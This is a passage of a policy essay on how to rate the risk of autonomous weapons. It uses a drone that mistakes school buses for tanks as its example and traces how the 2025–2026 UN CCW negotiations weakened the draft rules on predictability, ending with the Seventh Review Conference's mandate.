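- **Exposure**, the people and things within reach: five school buses use the roads in the search area.
- **Vulnerability**, whatever makes them easy to harm: the children get no warning, and their families cannot afford to leave.
- **Response**, the measures that reduce the risk: the army can switch the drone off remotely, and the drone cannot fly near schools.

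The reviewer uses this description to estimate how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, then looks up the rating in a matrix.

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
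| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

An attack on a full school bus would presumably count as major harm. If the drone sees each of the five buses once, the chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, so the risk is high. If the army flies the drone only at night, when the buses are empty, the harm might be light and the risk would be low. The rating therefore depends on both how the army uses the drone and how often the drone makes mistakes.

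The reviewer also adjusts the likelihood according to whether the evidence for it is strong, medium or weak. An estimate in the lowest band based on weak evidence can count the same as one in the next band based on strong evidence. Suppose the area has only one school bus, the chance of an attack on it is 10 per cent, and the risk is low. If that figure came from a few tests in clear weather, the reviewer could move it up a band, which would make the risk high. This is sensible because it gives an army a reason to test its weapons properly.

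### One in ten and one in a billion

The biggest flaw in the matrix is that its lowest band runs from 0 to 20 per cent. A weapon with a 1 in 10 chance of killing a busload of children gets the same rating, "low", as one with a 1 in a billion chance. If the harm is "serious" rather than "major", the rating drops to "negligible". Aviation's limits for "major" and "catastrophic" failures, which differ by a factor of 10,000, would both fall in this band.

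The band is also very easy to reach, because by the 3/n rule, 15 realistic tests without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 20 per cent. An army that ran 3,000 tests would get no better a rating in the matrix than one that ran 15, unless the reviewer treated the results of 15 tests as weak evidence.

The matrix also does not specify whether the likelihood is per attack, per year or per war, so an army could get the rating it wanted by choosing the period. Suppose a drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a full school bus on each mission. The risk of one mission is low, but over 1,000 missions the chance of at least one hit is 63 per cent, which makes the risk extreme.

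Blanchard and colleagues call the matrix an initial framework and acknowledge that critics have found problems with such tools. They warn that two reviewers may judge the same weapon differently. They mention replacing the bands with continuous scales as one alternative. This would distinguish odds of 1 in 10 from 1 in a billion, but an army could rarely test a weapon enough to show that its failure rate was anywhere near the lower figure.

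### Whose appetite for risk counts

A rating does not settle whether an army may use the weapon. Blanchard and colleagues would also weigh the danger against the military interest, using a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. In simplified notation, it is:

weight = (I × P) / (C × M)

*I* is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and *P* is the general importance of that principle. *C* is how much the military needs the weapon in this case, and *M* is the general importance of that military interest. The higher the result, the stronger the case for protecting the principle.

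Suppose reviewers score I and C as 1, 2 or 4 and treat P and M as equal. Two groups could then agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions about the drone. An army facing an invasion by tanks might score the interference as 2 and its need as 4, which gives 0.5 and favours using the drone. The families whose children ride the buses might score the interference as 4 and the army's need as 1, which gives 4 and favours a ban.

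Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers on the principles, because countries have not agreed on acceptable levels of risk and any figures could look arbitrary. They want a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to decide, but concede that it is hard to define whose views should count. The civilians in most danger often live in a country that did not choose the weapon and gains nothing from it. A chemical plant's neighbours are given a stricter risk limit than its workers, and the same reasoning would give these civilians more protection than the formula guarantees.

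The formula also does not fully match the law. An army may weigh military advantage against the incidental harm it expects to cause civilians, but it may never deliberately attack civilians, however great the advantage. Although Blanchard and colleagues say that the weighing may limit a principle but never eliminate it, the formula is safer for choosing among lawful weapons than for deciding whether a weapon is lawful.

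### The Geneva draft as a risk rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a later meeting. The result needed the acceptance of every member state.

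The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained many elements of ordinary safety regulation. Its threshold rule banned the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. By including "anticipated", the draft made explicit that the attacker must also know something about the weapon. An army that had never measured how often its drone mistook buses for tanks would have struggled to show that it could anticipate the effects.

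The proposed threshold was not numerical and depended on the circumstances, so the same drone might be acceptable in an empty desert but not in a city. Taking circumstances into account is reasonable, but it leaves the commander to decide how much uncertainty is too much.

The draft also recommended that states limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks that a weapon could make by itself, which a safety regulator would call operating conditions. These limits can matter more than the error rate. Suppose that a drone detects one school bus an hour for every ten square miles it searches, and mistakenly attacks one in ten of them. It would make an average of 0.1 mistaken attacks in an hour over ten square miles, but 24 in a day over 100 square miles.

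A cap on the number of attacks is especially useful because it works even if the testers got the error rate wrong. A drone that may attack only twice can make at most two mistakes. But the army would also have to limit the number of drones, since 1,000 of them could still attack 2,000 targets.

Most of the draft's safeguards were only recommendations. States "should" test weapons, conduct legal reviews, and review significant changes to how a weapon selects targets. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports criticism of this weakness and of an exception that let states keep unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures.

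The draft suggested testing with "realistic simulations", among other methods. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, warns that such simulations can indicate how simple systems will behave but cannot reliably test more complex ones. Although simulations cannot reliably show that a complex weapon is safe, they can still show that it is dangerous, which is a good reason to require them.

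### How "predictable" disappeared

An earlier version of the text called on states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The December draft replaced this with a call for effects that those people could adequately anticipate and control. Human Rights Watch asked the group to restore the old wording, arguing that human control would not be meaningful without these qualities.

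The two versions differ in substance because a weapon's effects can be predictable even when its decisions cannot be traced. A commander can anticipate the effects of an unreliable weapon by knowing, for instance, that it attacks one bus in ten. After an attack, however, investigators need records to find out why the weapon chose its target. Without them, the army may be unable to correct the fault or hold anyone responsible.

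The chair's draft of 5 June 2026 again recognised the need for predictability, reliability and traceability, according to Ireland's statement in the United Nations transcript. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, says that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors on 4 September, the last day of talks. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethics, and a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack.

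The group adopted the weakened text by consensus that night.

| | Draft of December 2025 | Text adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Use banned if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | No such ban |
| Understanding the weapon | States should test it and understand its effects | People must still be able to understand its use and expected effects |
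| Later changes to the weapon | States should review significant ones | No agreed rule |
| Weapons that change their own mission | Should need human intervention for significant changes | No requirement for human authorisation |
| Ethics | States should give it "due regard" | Omitted |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |

The new text no longer includes an explicit agreement that an army must not use an autonomous weapon if it cannot anticipate the effects. Indiscriminate weapons remain illegal because the text is not binding and leaves existing law in place, as Panama pointed out. The ICRC also regretted that the text mostly repeats general principles instead of giving developers and commanders specific guidance.

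The definition of an autonomous weapon, however, became broader in some ways. It covers a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. In the United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair explains that a system's capability matters, not its main purpose. A drone with an autonomous mode that the army promised not to use would therefore seem to count, although it could escape senior review under the Pentagon's directive.

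A broad definition might require states to review equipment that is not a weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari notes that an earlier draft referred to "functionally integrated" components, whereas the final text refers to components "operating together". The looser wording might cover sensors and computers that only sometimes pass data to a weapon. Reviewing whole networks could reveal failures that tests of each part would miss, but the network may change from one attack to the next.

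### Are new rules necessary?

Russia argues that existing law already fully covers autonomous weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for new bans or restrictions. It accepts the need for human control but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also says that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

The United States has objected to some of the same language. In March 2026 it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In September it praised the adopted text but said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It also wanted states to voluntarily share information about their practices.

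The best argument for this position is that all weapons involve some uncertainty, so requiring them to be "predictable" could rule out a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers it would replace. But this mainly supports defining the word or adding a comparison with human performance. A written ban on weapons whose effects an army cannot anticipate would either fill a gap in the law or, if existing law already forbids them, as Brazil maintains, add very little burden for law-abiding armies.

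Supporters of a treaty think general principles are not enough for weapons that choose their own targets. Austria warned that, without a treaty, states would interpret those principles in many different ways. According to Varella, Pakistan argued that governments should judge a safeguard by whether it addresses this century's problems, not by whether its wording already appears in the law of war.

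Support for negotiations has grown. In the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), a group of states called the draft a sufficient basis for completing the experts' task and backed a "two-tier" approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Varella reports that the number of states in favour of negotiating from the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during one week in March 2026. By November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states supporting a binding agreement at 98, although Jurist notes that some were only open to negotiating one.

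Singapore said it shared the hope for binding rules, but objected that a premature treaty would achieve little if the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account in a newsletter that favours a treaty, reports that a majority initially supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Under the consensus rule, a single country could block the proposal.

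Løvold describes how the proposal shrank during the final night from a protocol to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

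The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write the instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The group must now produce an instrument instead of a list of elements for one, but its members have not agreed that the instrument will forbid anything. The ICRC still wants the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects. Members could restore it, but the United States or Russia could remove it again.

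Løvold concludes that countries serious about regulation must negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. About 160 countries belong to the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five countries that border Russia have recently left. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a clear standard for its members' armies and arms exporters, but it could not make the largest military powers show that their weapons are predictable.
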